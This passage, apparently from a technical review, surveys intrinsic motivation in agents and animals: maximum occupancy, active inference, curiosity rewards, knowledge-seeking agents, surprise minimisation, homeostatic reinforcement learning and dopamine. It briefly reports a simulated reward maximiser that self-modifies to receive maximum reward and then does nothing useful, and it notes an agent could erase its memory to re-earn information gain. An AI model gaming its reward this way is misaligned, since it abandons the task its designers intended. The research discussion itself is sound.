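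Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force should have been zero in these examples. The diversity of paths comes from random noise, and if the noise is equally strong everywhere, it adds the same entropy from every starting point. Suppose a particle receives one of ten equally likely pushes at each step. After five steps its path entropy is 5 ln 10, or 11.5, wherever it began, so the entropy has no gradient to produce a force. Absorbing walls would change this by cutting some paths short, but Kappen pointed out that the particles in the examples bounced off the walls elastically, which does not change the entropy. He allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the box or the pole.

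If time is continuous, the path entropy is infinite. Kappen showed that a force could still arise if the entropy is measured relative to a reference process, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified one. His objection leaves the source of the reported behaviour unclear. It does not apply to the occupancy agent with the fatal action, whose paths vary because of its own choices and end when it dies.

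Other critics, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis, complained in a *New Yorker* article that the physics itself was made up, because real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball (2013), a science writer, discusses their article in *Stuck in the middle again* and replies that physicists often learn something by working out the consequences of an invented law. A video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, claimed that its software could earn money trading stocks without being told to, but Ball found little evidence in the video for such claims.

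### Simulations against agents paid to survive

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agent with reward maximisers in several simulated worlds. The reward maximisers usually received a reward of 1 for each step they survived. To keep them from being completely predictable, the experimenters made them choose a random action with a fixed probability ε, set so that the two kinds of agent lived equally long on average.

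In the arena of four rooms with food in the corners, each episode lasted 50,000 steps, and the reward agent received reward for food. The occupancy agent built up its energy and then travelled through all four rooms, visiting every cell unless each meal supplied very little energy. When its energy was low, it headed for food and varied its behaviour little or not at all. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it got far.

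When one room was noisy, agents with β above zero valued the unpredictable results of moving there, and they spent more time in the room as β increased. They spent less time there as γ increased, because an agent that looks further ahead has more reason to stay where it can reliably get food.

In another grid, a cat chased a mouse that had one food source and a home the cat could not enter. A mouse that maximised its action entropy often lured the cat around an obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive also lured the cat away, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise.

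In the cart-and-pole task, the agent died if the cart reached the edge of its track or the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. In episodes of 200,000 steps, the reward agent kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from danger. The occupancy agent moved along the track and swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing.

They also simulated a four-legged robot that "died" if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. The occupancy agent learned to walk, jump and spin, and it travelled much further than the reward agent, which often stayed in one place. When they gave the robot limited energy and put food far away, it went straight to the food and wandered only afterwards.

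In one simulation, an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined its randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent gained variety from working the lever. With β equal to α, the fence was open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent frees the pet only because the pet's position is part of the state whose entropy it maximises, so it would do the same for an inanimate object that moved the same way.

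The empowerment and active-inference agents varied their behaviour much less. An agent maximising five-step empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and one maximising three-step empowerment kept the pole near upright. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz, 2023) had already reported that both kinds of agent kept to a small set of states and actions.

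### Two food sources that may be empty

Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* that the earlier comparison put active inference at a disadvantage. The agents could observe everything, so the part of expected free energy that deals with ambiguous observations had no effect. He also argues that active inference need not settle on a single plan. In a version called generalised free energy, the agent minimises its average expected free energy minus the entropy of its plans, so it values variety too.

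Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) fixed the first of these problems. They placed each of three agents on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent could find out whether a source was full or empty only by standing on it. At each step, each source had a 20% chance of switching between full and empty. A full source restored 15 units of energy, and an agent could store up to 30. The agents updated their beliefs about the food in the same way but maximised different quantities.

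The occupancy agent kept travelling between the sources. It varied its actions more when it had over 15 units of energy and headed more directly for food when it had less. The active-inference agent had no preference among living states, but it assigned a low probability to death. A precision parameter, d, set how reliably it chose the action with the best score. At d = 0.5 it explored most of the grid and survived 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it survived 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time at one source.

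The most informative comparison is at d = 0.8, where the two agents had similar action entropy and lived for a similar length of time:

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

The active-inference agent made fewer trips than the occupancy agent at every precision that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried, so variable actions are not enough to make an agent range widely. The active-inference agent chooses partly at random, but it does not count the variety of its later choices in favour of a plan. An agent that used generalised free energy would, so Kiefer's second objection still stands.

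The ambiguity term also helps to explain why the agent stayed near food. Standing on a source removes the uncertainty in one observation, which improves the agent's score by ln 2, or 0.69, at every step, however much it already knows about the food. The term therefore works like a fixed reward for standing on a source. Scoring the agent on what it learns would probably not make it travel either. If it stayed at a source, it would gain 0.50 nats at every step by checking whether the food had changed. A source it had not visited for a long time would give it 0.69 nats, but only after an eight-step walk.

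The penalty for death also affected the results. The active-inference agent's own preferences gave death a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382 when summed over the discounted steps of being dead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100. With the implied penalty, the agent lived far longer but was nearly deterministic and used less of the grid, so their lower value made it more like the occupancy agent. With no penalty, it preferred to starve unless its precision was high.

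The comparison is less informative about empowerment. The empowerment agent planned five steps ahead, but the two sources are eight steps apart, so at one source it could not take the other into account. Its failure to travel may be due to its horizon rather than its objective. The occupancy agent's discount factor of 0.99 let it look about 100 steps ahead.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent both explores and survives, while the active-inference agent trades one for the other. They add that the occupancy agent has no parameter to tune, but it does have β, which they set to zero, and γ, which drastically changed the death rate in the example with the fatal action. The active-inference agent can also live much longer if its precision is high. Whether that makes it the worse agent depends on whether one values long life or wide travel, and the occupancy agent's objective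 already favours travel.

### A survival reward inside the entropy

The reward agents in the 2024 simulations were a weak comparison in one respect, because their behaviour varied only through random errors, which were as likely next to the cat as safely at home. The occupancy agent varies its behaviour mostly where variation is harmless.

In the example with one fatal action, this difference disappears. Suppose a reward agent slips on 36.7% of steps, choosing evenly among all four actions, and otherwise picks a safe action at random. It then takes the fatal action 9.2% of the time and each safe one 30.3% of the time, exactly like the occupancy agent with γ = 0.5. The two agents behave differently only when one safe action is slightly better than the others. The reward agent then takes the best action whenever it does not slip, which probably explains why the mouse nearly always circled the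 same way.

A fairer rival would receive a reward for survival and a bonus for action entropy. With a reward of 1 per step alive and γ = 0.5, such an agent takes the fatal action 3.8% of the time instead of 9.2%. With γ = 0.9, it does so about once in 480 million steps. In both cases it still chooses evenly among the safe actions. We therefore expect it to circle the cat in both directions, and probably to swing the pole a little less widely than the occupancy agent. It would also be easy to build, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their robot with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus action entropy, and set the reward to zero. Their main comparisons do not include this algorithm with a survival reward.

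The occupancy agent is in fact already an agent of this kind. If a state offers n actions, the entropy of the agent's choice is

H(A|s) = ln n − D(π‖even choice)

An animal with nine actions in every living state thus receives ln 9, or 2.20, for each step alive, minus a penalty if it doesn't choose among them with equal probability. The ln n term is an extrinsic reward because n, the number of available actions, depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities, and only the penalty is intrinsic.

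Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that without the ln n term, an agent chooses evenly among all its actions, whatever the danger. Such an agent maximises only the negative of the penalty, known as relative entropy. In the example, its value satisfies V = ln[(3e^(γV) + 1)/4], whose solution is V = 0, and it dies on a quarter of its steps. It can get at most zero from any step of life, the same as it gets from being dead. They take this as a reason to use absolute entropy, and they are right that relative entropy produces only a random walk. But it follows that the agent avoids death entirely because of the ln n term, which counts as an extrinsic reward.

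A defender can reply that nobody chose this reward as a goal. It follows from the definition of entropy and from what the animal's body can do, and it also makes the agent prefer places that offer more actions. This is an advantage over a reward that a designer writes by hand, provided there is a fact about how many actions an animal has.

Copying an action shows why that is doubtful. Suppose we add a fourth safe action that duplicates one of the other three. With γ = 0.5, the agent now dies on 5.6% of steps instead of 9.2%, even though it can't do anything new. Adding a copy of the fatal action instead would raise the figure to 15.8%. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in all these cases, because the agent can only make itself alive or dead, so by that measure even the original three safe actions are equivalent.

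A modeller who describes a rat's step as thirty patterns of muscle activity gives the rat a stronger motive to live than one who describes it as a single movement. A defender of the theory could count as separate actions only the commands that the nervous system can issue separately. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues leave open how an agent knows which actions are available, but suggest that it might perceive them as affordances, the possibilities for action that its surroundings offer. Either answer might settle the count for a real animal, but the strength of its survival motive would then depend on that count, and researchers would have to establish it before they could predict how much risk the animal will accept.

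### Kiefer's argument about death

The agent's caution also depends on giving death a value of zero. If a modeller instead let the dead agent keep choosing among four actions with no effect, death would have the same value as life, and the agent would choose evenly among its actions, including the fatal one.

Kiefer argues that the assumption of zero entropy is plausible only in toy models. In a physically realistic model, death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so the entropy of the whole system goes up. Death should therefore attract an agent that simply maximises entropy. In the example with the fatal action, suppose that the result of an action counts as much as the choice (β = 1) and that a dead body moves at random among 1,000 equally likely arrangements at every step. With γ = 0.5, the agent takes the fatal action 99.7% of the time.

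If only action entropy counts, a corpse's random movements add nothing, and the agent still avoids death. But we must then distinguish the agent's actions from events that merely happen to its body. Kiefer thinks the hidden constraint lies in this distinction. The modeller has assumed an agent with a repertoire of actions, and the agent's behaviour then preserves that repertoire. He regards this as an implicit version of the constraint that is explicit in active inference, where death is given a low preferred probability.

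Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept much of this. They agree that absorbing states play the same role in their account as preferences about death do in active inference, and that both kinds of agent combine a pressure to explore with a pressure to survive. They reply that their agent does this without strongly specified preferences. That is true of preferences among living states. In their simulations, they had to choose a penalty for death for the active-inference agent, whereas the occupancy agent's value of zero for death follows from the assumption that the dead have only one action. Kiefer's point is that their account still needs this assumption.

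### Variety without knowledge

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe their agent's behaviour as curious, but nothing in its objective rewards learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an unknown feature of the world can take two values. One action, READ, leads to one of two states, depending on the value, and so reveals it. The other, NOISE, leads at random to one of two states that reveal nothing. All four states are absorbing, so the agent's only choice is between READ and NOISE.

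When the two entropies are weighted equally, READ has a weight of e⁰ = 1, because its result is fixed, and NOISE has a weight of e^(ln 2) = 2, so the agent chooses NOISE two thirds of the time. With β = 0, it chooses each action half the time. An agent that valued knowledge would always choose READ. In the four-room arena, seeking variety also brings knowledge, because an animal that wanders everywhere finds out what is there. The occupancy agent, however, already had a complete map of that arena, so its wandering did not depend on having anything left to learn.

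## Curiosity, surprise and the search for knowledge

The maximum-occupancy animal keeps wandering through a world it already knows, whereas a curious animal should lose interest once it has nothing left to learn. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build curiosity into learning agents with rewards that depend on the agents' own predictions and beliefs. The choice of reward matters because some of these rewards can leave an agent staring at random noise forever.

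### Scoring what is interesting

Suppose an agent predicts its next state s′ with a model whose parameters θ it fits to everything it has seen. The simplest reward for curiosity is the prediction error, or surprise:

r = −ln p(s′|s, a, θ before)

Jürgen Schmidhuber used this kind of reward in 1991, and Pathak and colleagues took it up in 2017 for agents built from neural networks. Schmidhuber also introduced learning progress, which Oudeyer and Kaplan later explored further. It measures how much better the model predicts s′ once it has learned from it:

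r = ln p(s′|s, a, θ after) − ln p(s′|s, a, θ before)

The exploration bonus rewards novelty instead, and depends only on N, the number of times the agent has already taken this action in this state. Apart from a constant, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use

r = tanh²(1/√(N + 1))

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works:

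r = D( p(θ|history, s′) ‖ p(θ|history) )

The information term in active inference is an expected gain of this kind.

A television showing random noise illustrates how these rewards differ. Suppose the screen randomly turns black or white at each step, with a fixed probability of black that the agent doesn't know, and the agent initially considers every probability equally likely. The table gives the average of each reward for the first look and for the 99th, after 49 black screens and 49 white ones.

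| Reward | First look | 99th look |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Learning progress | 0.288 | 0.010 |
| Novelty | 0.580 | 0.010 |
| Information gain | 0.193 | 0.005 |

The agent that seeks prediction error gets stuck because the screen never becomes easier to predict. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the noise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works. At the first look, expected surprise consists of 0.193 information gain and 0.500 noise. By the 99th, almost all of it is noise. A deterministic world has no noise, so seeking surprise there is equivalent to seeking information.

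Whether the novelty seeker gets stuck depends on what it counts. If it counts its visits to the television, its reward for watching soon falls. But suppose it counts pictures, and the screen has 100 pixels that can each be black or white. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so it will practically never see the same one twice, and its reward stays at 0.580.

Learning progress and information gain both fade, as they should, when nothing is left to learn, but they are hard to compute. Computing information gain requires a probability for every way the world might work, and computing learning progress requires retraining the agent's model after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues ask whether a sequence model that learns from its context without retraining could supply the reward instead. They prove that no reward computed from finitely many of such a model's predictions matches information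 gain in every world.

Their best candidate rewards the agent for how much seeing a state improves predictions of everything that follows. It also rewards some observations from which the agent learns nothing lasting. Seeing a butterfly helps an agent predict where it will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows exactly how butterflies move. The problem disappears when the result of an action does not depend on the current state, as in many scientific experiments. The reward then approaches the true information gain over long sequences.

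### An agent that wants only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely, by seeking observations it considers improbable. Orseau later acknowledged in an interview (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*) that this worked only in deterministic worlds and that the agent might watch a television showing static forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Their agent is the clearest theoretical example of an agent with no reward input.

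It starts with a list of hypotheses about its world, which can include every computable world. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), its probability given what the agent has seen so far. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w(ν)ν(e), where e is a sequence of observations up to the end of the agent's planning period. In the form that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give, the value of a policy is

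V(π) = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) ln[ν(e)/ξ(e)]

with the outer sum over hypotheses and the inner one over the observations that might follow from π. This is the information that the agent expects to gain about which hypothesis is true.

The formula assigns no value to noise. If every hypothesis gives black a probability of one half, then ν(e) = ξ(e) and the logarithm is zero. Suppose instead that a closed box contains a red ball under one hypothesis and a blue ball under another, with equal weights. Opening it is worth ln 2, or 0.69. The 2011 agent would also value opening the box at 0.69, but it would value each look at a screen with 16 equally likely pictures at ln 16, or 2.77.

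Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids traps it could never leave. An agent that aimed only to predict well might jump into a trap where nothing changed, because all its predictions would then be correct. The knowledge seeker values changes in its beliefs, which would soon stop in such a trap. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which a Bayesian reward maximiser generally does not. These theorems concern an ideal agent. Leike and Hutter show that a computer can approach a nearly optimal policy for it, but cannot determine how close it has come.

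In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) built approximate versions of these agents and of a Bayesian reward maximiser. The programs differ only in the quantity they maximise, so the knowledge seeker has no reward input but otherwise works like the reward maximiser. Its objective is intrinsic because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes.

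In the main experiments, the agents explored a maze of 100 cells containing a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. When the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location, those that sought improbable observations stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. The knowledge seeker had nothing more to learn and moved at random. When the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze, the knowledge seeker ignored the dispenser and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

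*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis behind these experiments, reports that the noise seekers earned significantly more reward than the reward maximiser. Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward maximiser's poor result. An observer who saw only that maze could easily mistake a noise seeker for a reward maximiser. The observer could tell them apart using a dispenser that always gave reward, since it would be more attractive to the reward maximiser and of no lasting interest to the noise seeker.

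Orseau argues that knowledge also differs from reward because an agent cannot fake it. An agent cannot plant new knowledge in its environment, because it would already know what it had planted. In one of Aslanides' demonstrations, by contrast, a reward maximiser noticed a tile that would let it modify itself and went straight there. Every action then brought the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful again.

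Orseau's argument assumes that the agent's memory is secure. If an agent could erase what it knew about the ball in the box, and scored each gain against its current beliefs, it could open the same box repeatedly and gain another 0.69 each time.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave their agents the opposite objective. The reward is

r = ln p(s)

where p is a distribution fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. Familiar states therefore bring more reward than unfamiliar ones. With no reward for the tasks themselves, these agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and to escape from enemies in a maze.

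Unlike the animals in the free-energy account, these agents have no innate expectation of a healthy body temperature or a full stomach. They come to prefer whatever they have seen most often. They can still accept surprise now to avoid more later. Suppose an agent has spent eight steps outdoors and seen each of four kinds of weather twice. It estimates probabilities by counting, starting with one count for each kind of weather and one for the inside of a shelter. Its next step would have a surprise of 1.47 outdoors and 2.56 inside. If it goes inside and stays there, the surprise drops to 1.22 by the fifth step and 0.21 after fifty. The average surprise outdoors cannot fall below ln 4, or 1.39, if the four kinds of weather remain equally likely.

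The reward for a state changes as the agent accumulates experience. Berseth and colleagues therefore add the parameters of p and the time to the agent's state, which makes the reward a fixed function of the enlarged state. Standard learning algorithms can then maximise the objective. The same method turned the value of information into a reward on beliefs.

Seeking surprise and avoiding it can both produce skill because each is difficult in a different kind of environment. Berseth and colleagues compare the variety of states that three agents visit: a surprise minimiser, a novelty seeker and an agent that acts at random. In a stable environment, such as a maze where nothing else moves, the random agent stays near its starting point and its experience is almost as predictable as the surprise minimiser's. Avoiding surprise therefore takes no skill there, but reaching distant parts of the maze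 does. In Tetris, blocks fall and pile up in random configurations whatever the player does, so a novelty seeker can see new states just by watching, whereas a surprise minimiser has to keep clearing rows.

An objective leads to competence only when an unskilled agent would do badly at it. Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is mostly unstable, which is plausible for an animal exposed to storms and predators. But the animal also has to find out where food is, and a surprise minimiser in a quiet burrow has no reason to go looking. This is the dark-room problem again, and the usual reply relies on innate expectations, which this agent lacks.

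Furutanpey and Dustdar try to obtain both kinds of behaviour from one objective. Their agent maximises

U = I(θ; S′) − λE[H(S′|θ)]

The first term is the expected information gain, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for noise that the agent cannot learn to predict. On the television with the unknown proportion of black and white, the first look scores 0.193 − 0.050 = 0.143 when λ = 0.1. After three black screens and three white ones, the score is slightly below zero, so the agent leaves with a rough estimate of the proportion.

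Furutanpey and Dustdar illustrate the need for such an agent with two small grids. In one, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random, a task that suits surprise minimisers. The other is a maze with a single exit, where a surprise minimiser would stay still. They overstate their result when they describe the avoidance of surprise as emerging from the search for information, because they added the noise penalty themselves. With λ = 0, the agent is indifferent to noise once it has learned all it can. Their working version also replaces information gain with the count-based novelty reward, and they leave detailed comparisons with other agents to a later study.

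### Curiosity as a means to reward

A defender of reward can accept everything these agents do and still deny that curiosity is a rival to reward. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, point out that intrinsic motivation only adds to or replaces the external reward, and that the agent still maximises a single number. Their own proposal also rewards the agent, according to how many ways it could controllably rework its store of knowledge.

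Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) make the stronger argument that evolution selects whatever internal reward best serves fitness. If F(h) is the fitness that results from a life history h, the selected reward is

R\* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

where the average is over the lives of creatures that learn from R in the environments their ancestors faced. The best internal reward need not resemble fitness, because real creatures have short lives and limited foresight.

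Suppose an animal has a patch that yields one meal a day. An unexplored valley has a 25% chance of yielding three meals a day and otherwise yields none. An animal that looks only one day ahead expects 0.75 meals from the valley, so it stays at its patch and eats 30 meals in 30 days. If it also gets an internal reward worth half a meal for entering a new valley, it goes to look, returns if it finds nothing, and eats 44 meals on average over the same period. If the animal lived for only one day, the same bonus would make it lose a quarter of a meal on average. An animal that could plan 30 days ahead would explore without any bonus. On this account, curiosity makes up for poor foresight, and evolution should adjust its strength to the animal's lifespan and surroundings.

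Belikov (2026) observes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nature does not define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them some intrinsic preferences. This applies to hunger as much as to curiosity: a reward for eating is also an internal stand-in for fitness, so there is no special reason to treat food as the real reward and curiosity as a means to it.

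Lidayan, Dennis and Russell give a different version of the means-to-reward view. They treat intrinsic motivation as shaping, a way of adding rewards to help an agent learn, for an agent that is uncertain about its world. In the standard form of shaping, the designer chooses a potential Φ for each situation, here including the agent's beliefs, and adds

γΦ(new) − Φ(old)

at each step. Over an endless life, these additions sum to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, provided the potential stays bounded. They therefore cannot change which policy is best.

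For example, let Φ be minus the entropy of an animal's beliefs about whether food is on the left or the right. With even odds and γ = 0.9, a look that settles the question brings a shaping bonus of 0.69 at once and nothing afterwards. Waiting forever brings 0.069 at every step, which adds up to the same total. Looking brings the bonus sooner, though, which can help a learner that has not yet learned the long-run value of looking. Plain information gain gives 0.69 for looking and nothing for waiting, so unlike the shaping bonus, it is not strictly a means to reward and can lead the animal to give up reward for an answer it will never use.

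A theorem also supports the view of curiosity as a means to reward. AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser, explores too little to be sure of overcoming a bad initial bias. Leike and Hutter describe a variant, BayesExp, that seeks knowledge whenever it could gain more than a threshold amount of information and otherwise seeks reward. As this threshold shrinks over time, the share of steps spent exploring and the average shortfall from the best possible reward both fall towards zero. An agent can thus get more reward in the long run by sometimes pursuing knowledge as if it were an end in itself.

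### Reward as a means to activity

The maximum occupancy principle treats food as a means to varied activity, instead of treating curiosity as a means to reward. Natural selection may have favoured varied activity because it helped ancestors find food, but this does not refute the principle. Living animals could still eat in order to stay active, because a behaviour that evolved as a means can be an end for the animal itself.

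Finding that animals explore even when it brings no benefit would not show whether they need a reward signal. It would count against the view that they calculate the practical value of each piece of information, but evolution could have given them a general reward for novelty that operates even when exploring is useless. Testing an animal in a thoroughly familiar enclosure would be more informative. An animal driven by novelty or information should gradually lose interest in the enclosure, while one that values varied action should keep changing its routes. A defender of reward could still explain the changing routes by proposing an evolved reward for variety, but this would give the animal the same objective as the rival account does.

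One way to test whether food is an end or a means is to offer an animal two equally safe homes. One has abundant, tasty food but room for only a few movements. The other has many places to go and plain food, just enough to keep the animal fully active. If food is rewarding in itself, making it richer in the cramped home should eventually draw the animal there. If food matters only as fuel for activity, making it richer than the animal can use should not. To test whether curiosity exists because it served fitness, one could breed populations for many generations in worlds where wandering uses energy and never leads to food. If the claim is right, their curiosity should weaken.

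## Bodily set points, habits and dopamine

The physiological explanation of eating is older than those based on reward, control or varied activity. The body keeps quantities such as blood glucose and temperature near fixed levels, and a shortage triggers behaviour that corrects it. A creature built this way could survive without a reward signal. Most of the evidence on whether real animals have one anyway concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain cells release into other parts of the brain.

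### Control that maximises nothing

In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It had four units, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the middle of its range. The units were electrically connected, so each could move the others' needles. Whenever a needle went past its limits, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and this continued until all the needles settled. The machine's only feedback was whether each needle was within its limits, and it found a stable arrangement without ranking arrangements or estimating future returns.

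William Powers's perceptual control theory, from the 1970s, describes behaviour as a continuous loop. An organism senses a quantity p, compares it with a reference value p\*, and acts in proportion to the gap:

action = k(p\* − p)

Suppose shivering raises an animal's temperature at each step by half the gap between 37°C and its current temperature. Starting at 35°C, the animal reaches 36, 36.5 and then 36.75°C. If a cold wind removes 0.25°C per step, its temperature settles at 36.5°C, where shivering replaces the lost heat. The animal doesn't need to predict the wind. Powers held that organisms vary their actions to keep their perceptions constant. Experimenters can test this by disturbing the quantity they think an animal controls and seeing whether its actions cancel the disturbance.

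An observer could describe this loop as maximising minus the squared gap, but the loop itself neither adds up future gaps nor compares alternatives. If the cold animal has to wade through a stream to reach a warm spring, its temperature will fall before it rises, and a loop that responds only to temperature will turn it back. In Powers's theory, higher loops set the reference values of lower ones, so a loop that controls distance to the spring could override the discomfort of the stream. When bodily errors persist, the organism reorganises its loops at random, much as the homeostat did. But random changes are a slow way to discover a long sequence of steps, because a drop in temperature doesn't reveal which step caused it. Reinforcement learning uses a value function to give credit to early steps that lead to later rewards.

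### Reward as the closing of a gap

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine the two approaches. They represent the body's state H as a list of quantities hᵢ, each with a set point hᵢ\*, and define the animal's drive as its distance from the set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

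r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m are free parameters, with n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single shortage is its square. The reward for eating then depends on the rest of the animal's condition:

| Condition and meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of energy, eats 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 units short of energy, eats 2 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
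| 3 units short of energy, eats 7 | 9 | 16 | −7 |
| 3 units short of energy and 4 short of water, eats 2 | 18.4 | 16.0 | 2.3 |

Food is thus worth more to a hungrier animal and less to a thirsty one, and eating too much is punishing. Under the formula, animals also prefer a sure meal to a gamble with the same average amount of food. An animal that is 3 units short gets a reward of 5 for eating one unit, but an even chance of two units or nothing gives an average reward of 4. A fixed reward for each meal explains none of these effects. A designer could write a reward function that reproduced the whole table, but would have to add each effect by hand, whereas here they all follow from one formula.

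Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward also keeps the body as close as possible to its set points, as long as the animal discounts the future. Along any path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to

D(start) − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the drives along the way)

Suppose the drive starts at 9. A direct path takes it to 4 and then 0, while a dangerous one takes it to 16 and then 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total reward is 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6 for the direct path and −7 + 0.9 × 16 = 7.4 for the dangerous one. With γ = 1, the total is 9 for both, so the animal has no reason to avoid the danger. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to remain stable.

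This explanation of discounting is less secure than the proof, because discounting is needed only when the reward is the change in drive. If the animal instead received −D at every step, it would prefer the direct path even without discounting, with a total of −4 compared with −16. For γ below 1, the proof shows that the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. Since −D is a fixed function of the body's state, homeostatic reward is equivalent to an extrinsic reward, so the theory explains where reward comes from but does not eliminate it.

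Learning also allows an animal to act before its body deviates from a set point. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth, the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A loop that responds only to a present deviation would not warm a body that is already at the right temperature. In the homeostatic model, an agent learns the warming response because it reduces later deviations.

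A rival theory, called predictive homeostasis or allostasis, explains such responses without reward. It supposes that an expected demand shifts the set point in advance. Keramati and Gutkin read this theory as allowing only reflexes, such as shivering at a cue for cold. Their own theory implies that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when it gets the cue. They also propose an experiment to test their theory against simpler feedback models. Each lever press brings 1 gram of food for an hour, and then only 0.125 grams. Their theory predicts that the animal will press in a burst when the first small portion fails to bring it back to its set point, and then slow down. The simpler models, which only keep the animal above its set point, predict a direct change from a low steady rate to a high one.

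Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a meal will reduce the drive, because it cannot wait for digestion. They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. When the green key stopped working, a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in another. Only the group that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key. However, the total amount of water, not the route, determined when the animals stopped. The body's actual state thus ended the behaviour, but the taste of water was necessary to reinforce it. A single loop that acts on the bodily gap cannot easily explain this, which suggests that animals have a separate signal for learning.

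Some rewards do not fit the theory. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T that does not depend on drive. If each bite supplies one unit of energy and T = 2, the animal eats until it is one unit above its set point. This bonus is a primitive reward of the kind the theory was meant to explain. Keramati and Gutkin also leave open how to treat social rewards and novelty, which have no known set point, and note that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their young.

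The drive can also be interpreted in terms of the free-energy account. If an animal's probability of being in state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), its surprise equals its drive plus a constant. Keramati and Gutkin point out that reward is redundant in the free-energy account because the animal can reduce surprise directly, whereas the animal in their model has to compute a reward to learn. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends their theory to how bodily needs change learned values in the brain, makes a similar connection with active inference. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two accounts, so researchers have looked for the reward signal itself.

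### The case for a reward signal in the brain

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. The current supplied no food or water, so it could not correct a bodily deficit. A natural explanation is that it activated the mechanism by which food and water normally reinforce behaviour. The experiment did not show what that mechanism computes, because the current affects many cells at once.

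In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made a much more specific proposal when they compared the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys with the reward prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 always follows, with γ = 1. Before the monkey learns this, the juice produces an error of 1. Afterwards, the light has a value of 1, so the light produces an error of 1 and the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not come, the error is −1. Dopamine cells showed the same pattern. They first fired at the juice, later fired at the light instead, and paused when expected juice did not come.

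The match is impressive because a theory of learning predicted all three responses, including the pause. The signal could also plausibly change behaviour. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains that dopamine released after an unexpected reward strengthens recently active connections in the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. What an animal sensed just before the reward then has more influence over what it does.

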